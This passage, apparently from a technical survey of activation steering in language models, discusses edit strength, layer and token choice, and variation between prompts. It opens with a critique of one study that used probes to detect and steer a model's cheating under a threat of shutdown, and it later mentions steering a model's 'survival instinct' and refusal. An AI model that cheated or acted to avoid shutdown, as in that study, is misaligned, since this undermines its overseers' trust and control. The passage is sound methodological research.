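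The probes may also have learned to detect something other than cheating. A separate set of probes, trained on activations at the end of the prompt, scored 0.80 to 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Their scores fell to about 0.5 on experimental conditions left out of training, so they had mostly learned to recognize the condition rather than the cheating. If the probe used for suppression had a similar flaw, there would be little reason to expect its direction to control the model's behavior.

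The measurements are also noisy. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, agreed only moderately on which responses showed cheating, with a kappa of 0.44 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In the suppression experiment, one judge labeled 80% of the unsteered model's responses as cheating and the other labeled 33%. Across three conditions, suppression changed the average cheating rate by 0 points according to Sonnet and −9 according to Opus. With 30 to 50 responses per condition, the study could have missed a 20-point reduction in any one condition.

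The increase from 26% to 44% is uncertain because, with 50 responses in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 points, as large as the increase. The drop to 4% is clearer, so this experiment gives better evidence that a direction can suppress cheating than that it can produce it. In a second scenario, where the model could copy a stored answer, adding the "calm and confident" direction reduced cheating from 46% to 8%, and subtracting it also reduced cheating, to 0%.

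All of this comes from one person's tests on one model, in scenarios that all used the same threat of shutdown. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written or edited with a language model, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment.

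## How strong the edit is

In the cheating study, the added vector was 15% as long as the activation it changed. Many papers give only a raw coefficient, such as 4 or 20, which isn't enough to tell how strong the edit is. The coefficient multiplies a vector whose length depends on how the researchers built it, and the activation's length depends on the model, layer and token. For example, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) used coefficients of 15 in Qwen2.5-7B and 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, but the added vectors had lengths of 210.8 and 20.2.

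### Relative strength

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids the problem by making the added vector a fixed fraction of the activation's norm:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

Here ‖h‖ is the norm of the current activation and v has length one, so α is the size of the edit relative to the activation. The paper tests values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 at every layer of its three models.

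The formula recomputes the length at every token, which matters more in some models than in others. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports activation norms for seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the Llama and Qwen models, norms in the middle and later layers were fairly similar across prompts, except at the first token. In Gemma they varied much more. A fixed vector is therefore a stronger edit on some prompts than on others, especially in Gemma. Researchers who use a fixed vector can still report the ratio of its length to the typical norm at that layer.

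Layers can differ in how well they tolerate edits of the same relative strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that a fixed set of coefficients made a 2-billion-parameter model's output incoherent at layer 24, about 92% of the way through the network. The paper attributes this to the activation norm, which scales the effect of each coefficient and was about 188 at layer 24 but 75 at layer 22, making the edits about 2.5 times stronger. But if the added vector grows in proportion to the norm, its relative strength is the same at both layers, so something else must have made layer 24 more fragile, perhaps because few layers remained to correct the disturbance.

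### Angle and norm

Adding a vector turns the activation toward the direction and changes its length. If the activation starts perpendicular to the direction, the relative strength determines both effects.

| Relative strength | Turn toward the direction | New norm ÷ old norm | Original content after rescaling to the old norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 27° | 1.12 | 89% |
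| 1 | 45° | 1.41 | 71% |
| 2 | 63° | 2.24 | 45% |
| 10 | 84° | 10.05 | 10% |

The last column matters because transformer layers normalize their input. At a relative strength of 2, the next layer receives less than half the usual amount of everything else in the activation, including information about the text's topic and how the sentence began. This is one reason strong edits produce incoherent text.

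Edits with the same relative strength can turn activations by different amounts, depending on the activation's starting direction. With v = (1, 0), adding 5v to either (3, 4) or (−3, 4) has a relative strength of 1. The first activation becomes (8, 4), which is a turn of about 27° and makes it 79% longer. The second becomes (2, 4), which is a turn of about 63° and makes it 11% shorter.

Aparin and Gaintseva therefore measured the angle and the norm separately. They used difference-in-means directions for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, and edited every token at a layer three-quarters of the way through each network. Two of their models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, are small.

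Probes trained on activations rescaled to length one worked about as well as probes trained on the full activations, while probes trained on the norm alone were close to useless. For these concepts, then, the information is in the activation's direction rather than its norm.

The norm still affects whether the text stays coherent. The researchers rotated activations until their cosine with the direction was 0.7. If an activation starts out perpendicular to the direction, reaching that cosine by addition means adding a vector about as long as the activation itself. With the angle held fixed, making the activation 20% longer than it was before steering reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. The scores for the intended behavior changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

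The experiments show that two edits with the same effect on the concept can leave the model in very different condition, but they don't test why. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information besides the concept. But lengthening the whole activation leaves the proportions unchanged, and the next layer's normalization mostly removes the extra length. A more likely explanation is that later layers add their output to a longer vector, so what they add in response to an unusual state changes it less.

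### How behavior changes as strength rises

A weak edit usually has no visible effect, a stronger one changes the behavior, and a still stronger one ruins the text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that most traits grew more pronounced up to a low or moderate coefficient and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. A few traits, mostly of format or style, kept gaining from stronger steering. The decline in the other traits doesn't necessarily mean that the direction had begun to oppose them, because incoherent text can't express much of anything. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also found, in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B, that output quality worsened as a uniform edit for honesty or compassion grew stronger.

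Some behaviors change suddenly as the edit gets stronger. The code markers in Gemma's JSON answers disappeared once the edit crossed a certain strength, and the backtracking vector that worked in the reasoning model needed at least a moderate strength. But a sudden change in the output doesn't require a sudden change inside the model. Suppose a word's logit starts 4 below its only competitor's and rises by 2 with each increase of 0.1 in relative strength. The logit rises steadily, but the word becomes the more likely choice only when the relative strength passes 0.2.

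| Relative strength | Logit difference | Probability of the word | Word chosen if the model always takes the likelier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | No |
| 0.1 | −2 | 12% | No |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50% | Tie |
| 0.3 | +2 | 88% | Yes |
| 0.4 | +4 | 98% | Yes |

As the edit gets stronger, the logit rises in a straight line, the probability follows an S-shaped curve, and the chosen word switches all at once. Averaging over prompts smooths out the switch if the prompts start with different logit differences. So whether a study reports a threshold or a gradual rise depends partly on what it measures and how varied its prompts are.

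The curve can also reverse direction while the text is still coherent. In the second cheating scenario, for example, the rate was highest with no edit. A single "steerability" score would not show this.

Even without such reversals, a slope fitted to the curve is hard to interpret. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) found that responses were not proportional to strength, so the slope depended on the strengths tested, and a behavior already near 100% had little room to rise. The paper instead measures how far apart two curves are along the strength axis. If one model reaches a 50% refusal rate at a relative strength of 0.2 and another reaches it at 0.4, the second needs twice the relative strength, regardless of either curve's shape near the top.

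### A natural value and an extreme one

A relative strength doesn't show whether an edit has taken a feature outside its natural range. Che and Li tested this with the "unknown entity" feature that Ferrando and colleagues had used to make Gemma 2 2B-IT decline questions. They first repeated the published steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, using a vector of length 400, roughly twice the activation's norm. Abstention rose from 33% to 79%. Under the original study's string-matching rule, 92% of the same responses would have counted as abstentions.

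Che and Li then tested two values of the feature on 400 new questions, setting it only at the last token of the entity's name. One value was high but natural, near the 95th percentile of the feature's unedited values. The other was the value that the published steering reaches at that token.

| Value of the feature | Abstentions out of 400 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8, highest 31.7) | 148 (37.0%) | |
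| High natural value, 15.5 | 154 (38.5%) | +1.5 points |
| Extreme value, 117.8 | 196 (49.0%) | +12.0 points |

The 95% interval for the natural value runs from −1.2 to +4.2 points, so any real effect is probably small. Eighteen answers changed to abstentions, and 12 abstentions changed to answers. The extreme value had a clear effect, 10.5 points more than the natural one, with an interval of 6.4 to 14.6.

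The edit's strength at that one token explains only part of the published result. Editing that token alone raises abstention by 12 points, while the published edit gives the feature the same extreme value there and raises abstention by 46. The published edit also adds the vector at every later token of the prompt, which probably accounts for most of the difference.

The natural edit, which moves the feature from its median to 15.5, takes an added vector about 38 units long by Che and Li's conversion, or roughly 15–20% of the activation's norm. This is a common steering strength, but it already moves the feature to the upper end of its natural range. A study should therefore report the component before and after the edit as well as the relative strength.

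An edit that works only outside the natural range shows that the direction can control the behavior, but not that the model ordinarily uses it that way. The extreme value may work like the oversized edit to the two-signal unit, which made the unit fire without the second signal it normally needs.

Natural-sized edits can be enough for other directions, such as the refusal direction that Che and Li tested in the same model. So the weak result for the "unknown entity" feature doesn't mean that such edits never work or that the test can't detect them.

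### Function vectors at natural size

Shih and colleagues compared natural and unnatural strengths for function vectors, which are meant to make a model perform a task such as translation. A function vector is an average of the outputs of a few attention heads while the model performs the task. They tested present-to-past-tense conversion in Qwen2.5-7B and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B, so the results come from models well above 3 billion parameters.

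Each prompt gave ten worked examples and then a new word. In a second version, the researchers shuffled the answers among the examples, so the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then tried to make the models do the task anyway by editing the last token's activation at one layer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. A score of 1 matches the gain from copying in the unshuffled prompt's activations at that layer and every later one. This copying made both models choose the right answer on all 64 test prompts.

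| Edit at the last token of the shuffled prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its working strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Correct prompt's activation, copied at one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the function vector's length | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Another task's function vector, equal length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
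| Random vector, equal length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

"Natural size" is the distance between the activations for the shuffled and correct prompts. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median distance in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shrank them to natural size, the vectors had almost no effect.

The comparison vectors show how much the effects of the large edits depend on direction. In Llama, only the right task's function vector worked, so length alone can't explain its effect. In Qwen, another task's vector did at least as well as the right one. The Qwen vector would have seemed fairly specific to its task if it had been compared only with a random vector, which scored 0.18 against its 0.54. An equally long vector built for a different purpose is a stricter control than a random one.

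The ratios of 77 and 26 need careful interpretation because the correct and shuffled prompts produced nearly the same activation at the edited site, and copying in the activation from the correct prompt had no useful effect. The model probably wasn't relying on task information there, so a natural-sized edit had little to reproduce. Shih and colleagues note that the task could be represented at another token or spread over several layers. The result shows that a vector can succeed without recreating the model's natural state, but it doesn't show that natural-sized steering would fail everywhere.

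The group also tested whether the network turns the large added vector into a lasting representation of the task. They added the vector at the usual layer and subtracted it some layers later. The task-specific effect vanished unless they subtracted it late in the network, from around layer 22 in Qwen and layer 18 in Llama. Before those layers, the effect depended on the added vector still being in the residual stream.

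A natural-sized edit did work in another of their experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write the state after each one. They shifted part of the activation for a written state by the average difference between two states, without changing the visible text. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, while random edits of equal dimension gave about 2%. In the first version, one direction was enough. A function vector also worked there, producing the intended next state 64% of the time, but its edit was 2.2 times as large and lay mostly outside the part of the activation that the natural-sized edit used.

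### One vector, four tasks

Despite its name, the "strength" α does not always set the amount of a single concept, such as sentiment. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers common language models toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Each strength produces only its own task.

In one task, the steered model must write with negative sentiment. For example, it might be asked for a few sentences about a weekly trip to the corner shop, and it succeeds if a judge model rates its reply as negative. Hewitt found the vector by gradient descent, adjusting it step by step to make the desired replies more likely, with a penalty based on KL divergence to limit other changes to the model's predictions.

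A second experiment produced two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task. Adding both steers it toward a third, unrelated task.

The experiments contradict two ideas that Hewitt takes from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. One is that a feature's intensity corresponds to the length of its vector, and the other is that adding two vectors combines their features. If both ideas always held, doubling a vector could only strengthen its effect, and adding two vectors could only mix their effects.

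A toy network shows how the strength of an edit could select a behavior. Suppose one unit raises the score for behavior A once the component along v passes 1, and another cancels that effect once the component passes 2. Behavior A then appears only between 1 and 2. If a third unit promotes behavior B above 3, the same direction produces A at one strength and B at another, with neither in between. Similarly, a sum can have an effect that its parts lack if a unit fires only when it receives two signals. In principle, ordinary nonlinear units are enough to produce these effects, though Hewitt's models may do something more complicated.

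The main objection is that Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way. A residual stream has so many dimensions that an optimizer may find a strange direction that no one would get by averaging activations. In that case, the result would show what is possible in a network but would be little evidence about a typical difference-in-means vector.

Hewitt rejects the idea that averaged vectors are more natural than trained ones. Trained vectors often steer better while preserving text quality, and the average of many activations is itself an unusual point that the model may never produce. Hewitt invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes these cases.

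Che and Li's natural range is one candidate, and it could exclude any of the four strengths that push the component beyond its ordinary values. If all four stayed inside the range, the objection would be much weaker. Even then, the experiment would not show how often such vectors arise without training for them. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may work linearly. The safe conclusion is that researchers have to test whether strength scales one concept for each vector they use. This requires scoring other behaviors as well as the intended one at each strength, because a vector that appears to stop working at high strength may have started to produce a different behavior.

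### States that no prompt produces

Strong steering may produce an activation that the model never reaches by reading text. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that a steered activation almost never exactly matches one produced by a prompt. A model's vocabulary and prompt length are limited, so it has a finite number of possible prompts, and at any layer those prompts produce only separate points in a continuous space.

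For any two prompts, the proof uses the squared distance between the steered activation from one and the natural activation from the other. Because transformers are sufficiently smooth functions of their weights, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only for a set of weights that random initialization has zero probability of producing. One example with a nonzero distance rules out the first possibility, and earlier work shows that the distance almost surely stays nonzero after ordinary training. The result covers difference-in-means vectors as well as random ones. If someone chooses a vector to make two activations match at one token, the activations almost surely differ again at the next.

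Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B-it. Their method tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompt from unedited activations every time, but failed at the first token for all steered activations. When they accepted the closest token instead of requiring an exact match, the method usually recovered the original prompt, even at high strengths. The steered activation was far from the activations of every prompt of that length, but it was still closest to the original prompt's.

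The theorem applies equally to an edit of 0.1% and one of 200%, so it provides little information about strength. Che and Li point out that installing a natural value can also create a state that no prompt produces, since the rest of the activation still comes from a different input. Interpreting an experiment depends on how far the edited state is from natural ones and whether later layers process it differently. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work.

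### What a failed edit rules out

If a direction has no effect at one strength, that strength may be too weak or already past the useful range. Che and Li would have found no clear effect on abstention if they had tested only the natural value of their feature, and testing only the extreme value would have hidden how little the natural one does. Testing the function vectors only at their natural size would have made two working vectors look ineffective.

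A convincing negative result therefore requires testing a range of relative strengths, from one with no visible effect up to one that makes the text incoherent, in steps small enough not to skip a narrow working range. In the toy example with logits, moving from 0.1 to 0.4 would skip the whole transition, although the behavior would still be present at 0.4. In the toy network with two behaviors, moving from 0.9 to 2.1 would miss behavior A.

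Ward and colleagues could not make a base model backtrack at any strength they tried, which is fairly strong evidence that their edit was not simply too weak. In Gemma, adding the faulty detection vector increased fabrication, so a stronger push in the same direction would not have been an obvious fix. A strength sweep can't correct a badly chosen direction, and even a complete sweep covers only the layer and tokens that the researchers edited.

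## Which layer and which tokens are edited

An edit to a transformer can affect only later layers, both at the edited token and, through attention, at the tokens that follow. In a state-tracking experiment, Shih and colleagues edited the token for the current state at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In one version of the task, the edit affected the model's next prediction mainly through a single attention link at layer 22, and cutting that link removed 94% of the effect. The same edit above layer 22 would have come too late to act through that link.

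After an early edit, many later layers can use the change, but they can also undo it, and the model may not yet have formed the concept. A late edit passes through few layers, so it mostly changes the next-token scores. Editing a middle layer is a compromise between the two.

### What happens to an edit in later layers

The residual stream is a running sum, so an added vector tends to last longer than a deletion. Suppose a model has a component of 3 along a direction by layer 10, and later layers add another 2. Adding 4 at layer 10 gives a final component of 9, provided the later layers behave as before. Deleting the component at layer 10 removes only the 3, because the later layers still add their 2. For this reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* deleted its direction at all 80 layers of its model.

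Editing one layer also changes how later layers behave. Patrawala and colleagues found that layers cancel part of the previous layer's output, mostly in the first two-thirds of a network, so later layers may cancel more of an early edit. They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Phi models, where an added vector might persist through more layers.

*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) found that later layers strongly correct for edits in diffusion language models, which refine a passage over several steps instead of writing it one token at a time. After an edit at layer 6, a probe's readings in the final layers were almost the same as without the edit, unless the edit was extreme.

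Other measurements seem to show the opposite. In Pythia models of 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) rotated activations slightly and found that the distance between edited and unedited activations grew about 25-fold by the final layer. Some of this growth could come from the activations themselves getting longer. But the angle between steered and unsteered activations doesn't depend on their length, and in *One Model, Many Minds* (2026) it rose from about 12° at the steering layer to over 40° at the last.

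These results are compatible. An edit might add 3 along v, and a few layers later the component along v might be only 1 higher than usual, while the model's responses to the edit have moved the activation by 10 in other directions. The edit can therefore still affect the model after the component along v returns to its usual value. Sometimes, though, the edit works only if the added vector itself stays in the residual stream, as with the function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested.

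### Why a fixed coefficient changes meaning with depth

Every layer adds to the residual stream, so activations usually get longer with depth. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that rescales its stream at each step to limit this growth. If every addition had length 1 and was perpendicular to the others, the stream would have length √n after n additions, which is 2 after 4 additions and 6 after 36. A steering vector of length 1 would then be 50% as long as the activation after 4 additions and about 17% as long after 36.

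Activation length doesn't always grow steadily across layers. Figures in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) imply that activations in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct have an average length of about 323 at layer 26, 411 at layer 27 and 285 at layer 28, the last layer. A vector of length 300 would therefore be 93%, 73% and 105% of the average activation length at those layers.

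Some layer comparisons are hard to interpret because the same coefficient makes a stronger edit in an early layer, where activations have smaller norms. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that later layers of Gemma 2 2B were generally better places to steer, and that large coefficients hurt accuracy in early layers. These results may reflect the strength of the edit as much as the depth of the layer.

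Steering with a multiple of the raw difference-in-means vector doesn't fully solve the problem, because its length also changes with depth, at its own rate. Norms also grow with model size, which is another reason to set strength relative to the norm, as *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) does.

### Where steering works best

The usual advice is to steer in the middle of the network. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) found the largest effects there in every model they tested, including BTLM-3B, a 3-billion-parameter transformer, and Mamba-2.8B, a similarly sized network that carries a compressed memory from token to token instead of using attention. They added difference-in-means vectors for behaviors such as sycophancy and measured the probability of the answer that matched the behavior in two-option questions.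 The effects were modest, at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and several behaviors barely changed.

Vo and colleagues, who studied how a trait can pass from one model to another through training data that never mentions it, found a much later peak. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, then averaged the difference between the copies' activations and the original model's on the same prompts. They added this direction to the original model at each of its 28 layers in turn, at every token it generated, with a strength of 93% of that layer's average norm. The test prompts asked the model to choose an animal, and without steering it never mentioned an owl in 300 answers.

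| Layer edited | Answers that mention an owl |
|---|---|
| 1–20 | 2% or less |
| 21 | 12% |
| 22 | 20% |
| 23 | 30% |
| 24 | 72% |
| 25 | 80% |
| 26 | 98% |
| 27 | 51% |
| 28 | 8% |

A random vector of equal length did not exceed 4% at any layer. A decoy, the difference between two dolphin directions from separate sets of prompts, never exceeded 1.3%. The edits at earlier layers were strong enough to affect the answers, since the layer 16 edit shortened them by 14%, compared with 19% at layer 26. Vo and colleagues have no explanation for the drop after layer 26.

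The best layer also depends on the direction. A direction that contrasted owl prompts with dolphin prompts produced owls in 99.7% of answers by layer 23. At half the strength, it had some effect from layer 17.

Late layers also worked best in small models when the target was a particular fact. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, steered Gemma-2-2B from London toward Paris. After an edit at layer 22 of 26, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while an edit at layer 13 had no effect. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, an edit at layer 13 worked and one at layer 8 didn't.

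Billa's explanation uses the logit lens, which applies a model's output weights to an intermediate activation to see what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. For five kinds of prompt, including arithmetic and word opposites, the logit lens never gave the right token in Gemma's first 16 layers. The later layers where it did were mostly the ones where steering worked. A linear probe could identify the target answer with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing. As with fake entities in the same model family, detection was possible well before the layers where steering worked.

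In these factual experiments, Billa added the raw difference in means at each layer, so the relative strength of the edit varied with depth. This variation may explain part of the pattern. The sweep by Vo and colleagues avoids this problem.

The table below compares these layers with several from the middle of other networks. The Llama 2 result is an earlier one that Vo and colleagues cite. The Gemma-2-9B result comes from Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, and the refusal results from Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*

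| Model | Behavior | Effective layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Answering A or B to match a behavior | 13 of 32 | 41% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Refusal | 12 of 28 | 43% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Answering A or B to show short-term thinking | 21 of 42 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal | 15 of 26 | 58% |
| OLMo-2-1B | Saying Paris instead of London | 13 of 16 | 81% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Saying Paris instead of London | 22 of 26 | 85% |
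| Qwen2.5-7B | Mentioning an owl | 26 of 28 | 93% |

One possible explanation is that late edits work when the same words, such as "Owl" or "Paris", are right on every prompt, because the edit can promote those words directly. In the A-or-B tests, the answer that shows the behavior is A on half of the questions and B on the other half, so always promoting one letter wouldn't help. Later layers have to combine the direction with the question, which requires an earlier edit. Nobody has tested this explanation by sweeping across layers with both kinds of target in one model. The refusal results are weaker evidence because Cheng and colleagues used Arditi and colleagues' method, which excludes the last fifth of the layers.

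*Where to Steer* (2026) reports that the best layer can differ between inputs, even within one task. *Control Reinforcement Learning* found different best layers in Gemma 2 2B for ambiguous and unambiguous questions in a social bias test. The best layer in a sweep is therefore the best on average across inputs.

### Which tokens supply the vector and which receive it

Hundia and colleagues tested five behaviors in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They took the steering vector from activations averaged over all the tokens of a reply, from the reply's last token alone, or from the prompt's last token. A judge model scored the steered replies from 0 to 1. The table gives the score at the best layer for two cases.

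| Source of the vector | Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | Survival instinct, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the reply | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Without steering, the scores were 0.25 to 0.28 for hallucination and 0.33 to 0.41 for survival instinct. The last token of the reply was the weakest source overall, but neither of the other two was best for every behavior. Testing only the average over replies would have made Qwen's survival instinct seem almost impossible to steer.

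The choice of which tokens to edit affects how strong the edit can be. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used these maximum coefficients:

| Tokens edited | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All reply tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

A coefficient of 5 is a small edit at one position but the maximum when applied to the whole prompt. Edits to the whole prompt may do more damage because they are all in place before the model writes its first word and can affect every later token. The number of edited tokens doesn't explain these limits, since a reply can be longer than its prompt.

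Later layers may also correct some tokens more than others. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted how many layers partly reversed what the previous layer did. The average was 12.4 at line breaks and 7.6 at the word "sustainability". The word "assistant" also had a high count. Line breaks and "assistant" appear in chat templates, where refusal studies often take their vectors, but Patrawala and colleagues didn't test whether steering is harder there.

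### What the vector acts on

An attention head scores each earlier token to determine how much to take from it, then copies a transformed version of that token's activation. A steering vector could change the scores, the copied content, or both. Cheng and colleagues tested which of these changes when steering refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They added a difference-in-means vector at every token to produce refusal on harmless prompts and subtracted it to suppress refusal on harmful ones.

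To isolate the effect of the attention scores, one test ran the model without steering before each new token and saved its scores, then ran it on the same text with steering but forced it to use the saved scores. Other tests blocked the vector's effect on the copied content or on the MLPs. The table shows how many percentage points each change reduced steering performance by, averaged over the three models.

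| What the researchers blocked | Loss when producing refusal | Loss when suppressing refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to attention scores | 6 | 11 |
| All changes to the content attention copies | 67 | 61 |
| Only the vector's direct effect on that content | 46 | 48 |
| The vector's direct effect on the MLPs | 46 | 44 |

Freezing the attention scores reduced the effect by only 8.83 points on average across both tests. Most of the effect therefore passes through the content that attention heads copy and through the MLPs, rather than through changes in where the heads attend. The reductions for the separate routes don't add up to 100 because the routes interact. Of the two small models, Gemma showed the largest reduction in refusal suppression when the copied content was blocked, while Llama showed it when the direct effect on the MLPs was blocked.

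Editing every token may make the attention scores less important. The scores are weights that sum to one, so if every token carries the same added vector, a head copies about the same amount of it whatever the scores are, apart from differences in normalization. If only one token carries the vector and has a weight of 0.3, the head copies only 30% as much. Attention scores could therefore matter more for edits at a single token, which Cheng and colleagues didn't test. The saved scores also came from text that steering had already shaped, so the test doesn't remove every influence of steering on attention.

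About 10% of the connections between model components were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. In the two small models, Cheng and colleagues trained two other refusal vectors. The three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the important connections for any two overlapped by about 90% or more. One trained vector in Gemma promoted only meaningless words when projected onto the output vocabulary, but it promoted words such as "forbidding" after passing through the weights an attention head uses for copying. Cheng and colleagues tested one layer per model, and an edit at a later layer would pass through fewer attention layers.

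### Choosing a layer fairly

Testing many layers and reporting only the best overstates the effect. Suppose an edit does nothing, and the measurements at 30 layers have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best layer will then show a gain of about 10 points on average. Paulo and colleagues' main comparison takes the highest probability across layers when adding a vector and the lowest when subtracting it, so noise alone could make steering appear to work both ways. Their appendix does give the results for each layer.

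The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) did this with Llama 2 7B Chat in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. For each behavior, they used 500 questions to compute the vector, 200 to choose the layer and strength, and the rest for the final test. They discarded any setting where more than 5% of the answers were invalid or where the model gave the same answer more than 95% of the time. Without the second rule, a model that always answers "A" could be counted as successfully steered.

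Hundia and colleagues also kept separate validation and test prompts. They tried five strengths at each of 22 layers, or 110 combinations per behavior, and in the open-ended tests rejected settings that made more than a few of the 32 replies incoherent. To shorten the search, they ranked the layers by how well the steering direction separated the training examples:

d′ = |m₁ − m₂| / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

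Here m₁ and m₂ are the average components along the direction for examples with and without the behavior, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. For example, averages of 5 and 2 with standard deviations both equal to 1 give d′ = 3. On multiple-choice questions, the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement, and the best of the top three achieved 97%. For open-ended replies, the top three achieved 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens supplied the vector.

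This seems to conflict with Billa's finding that answers can be easy to separate in layers where steering fails. But Hundia and colleagues started at layer 10, which excluded the earliest layers. They also stopped at layer 31, which excluded the last quarter of Gemma-2-9B, so they could have missed a peak as late as the one for owls. Ranking by d′ is therefore a good way to shorten a sweep, but it doesn't show which layers are safe to skip.

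Vo and colleagues report results for all 28 layers, so readers can see whether the best layer is part of a consistent pattern or an isolated spike. The gradual rise to layer 26 is hard to attribute to chance. But they chose that layer using the same 20 prompts as in their main steering results, so the 98% may be slightly high.

Studies that compare models need to match relative depth, because layer 13 is 81% of the way through OLMo-2-1B but only halfway through Gemma-2-2B. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) aimed for similar relative depths. But for Gemma-2-27B, the researchers chose layer 22 over layer 34 because it showed more of the resistance they were studying. They also chose a layer for Llama-3.3-70B after seeing favorable results, and they acknowledge that this could introduce bias. Sweeping the same range of relative depths in each model, with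 the same selection rule, would avoid the problem. Suppression and production need separate sweeps, since the best layer for one may not be the best for the other.

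## How much the effect varies, and which controls it needs

A layer that steers best on average can still move many prompts the wrong way. Suppose an edit is meant to make a behavior more likely. It raises the probability by 20 points on 70 of 100 prompts and lowers it by 20 points on the other 30. The mean change is

(70 × 20 − 30 × 20) / 100 = +8 points

Very different edits can have the same mean.

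| Effect on 100 prompts | Mean change | Prompts that move the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| All rise by 8 | +8 | 0 |
| 40 rise by 20, 60 don't move | +8 | 0 |
| 70 rise by 20, 30 fall by 20 | +8 | 30 |

A significance test on the mean won't reveal the problem. In the last row the standard error is about 1.8 points, so the mean is more than four standard errors above zero. A stronger edit may not help either. If every shift doubled, the mean would rise to +16, but 30 prompts would fall by 40 points.

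### Inputs that steer backward

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found this pattern in real steering vectors. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets of two-option questions, mostly about a model's personality and attitudes. They added a difference-in-means vector at several positive and negative strengths and measured the logit of the answer that shows the behavior minus the logit of the other answer. A question's steerability is the slope of this difference against strength.

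For every behavior, some questions had a negative slope, meaning the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on them. In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes. This could mean that the vector has no consistent effect, since it would then push about half the questions each way. But in some datasets, such as one on preferring small immediate rewards, the slopes formed two separate clusters, which suggests that the vector affected two groups of questions differently.

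Part of the variation came from whether "Yes" or "No" was the answer that showed the behavior. Suppose a vector shifts the logit difference by 2 toward the behavior and also by 3 toward "Yes". The total shift toward the behavior is +5 when "Yes" shows it and −1 when "No" does. If the questions are split evenly between the two, the mean shift is +2, but half the questions shift away from the behavior. Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data to prevent this, but many vectors still worked better for one label than the other. The favored label differed between datasets, and much of the variation remained unexplained.

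Steerability depended mostly on the dataset. Datasets ranked similarly in the two models (rank correlation 0.77), although the models differ in size, architecture and training data. The vectors also worked fairly well after the researchers changed the system or user prompt, but they tended to work less well the more the change altered the model's unsteered behavior. This correlation was weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen), but it matters for producing behaviors, because that means steering a model toward something it doesn't normally do.

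### What predicts a reliable direction

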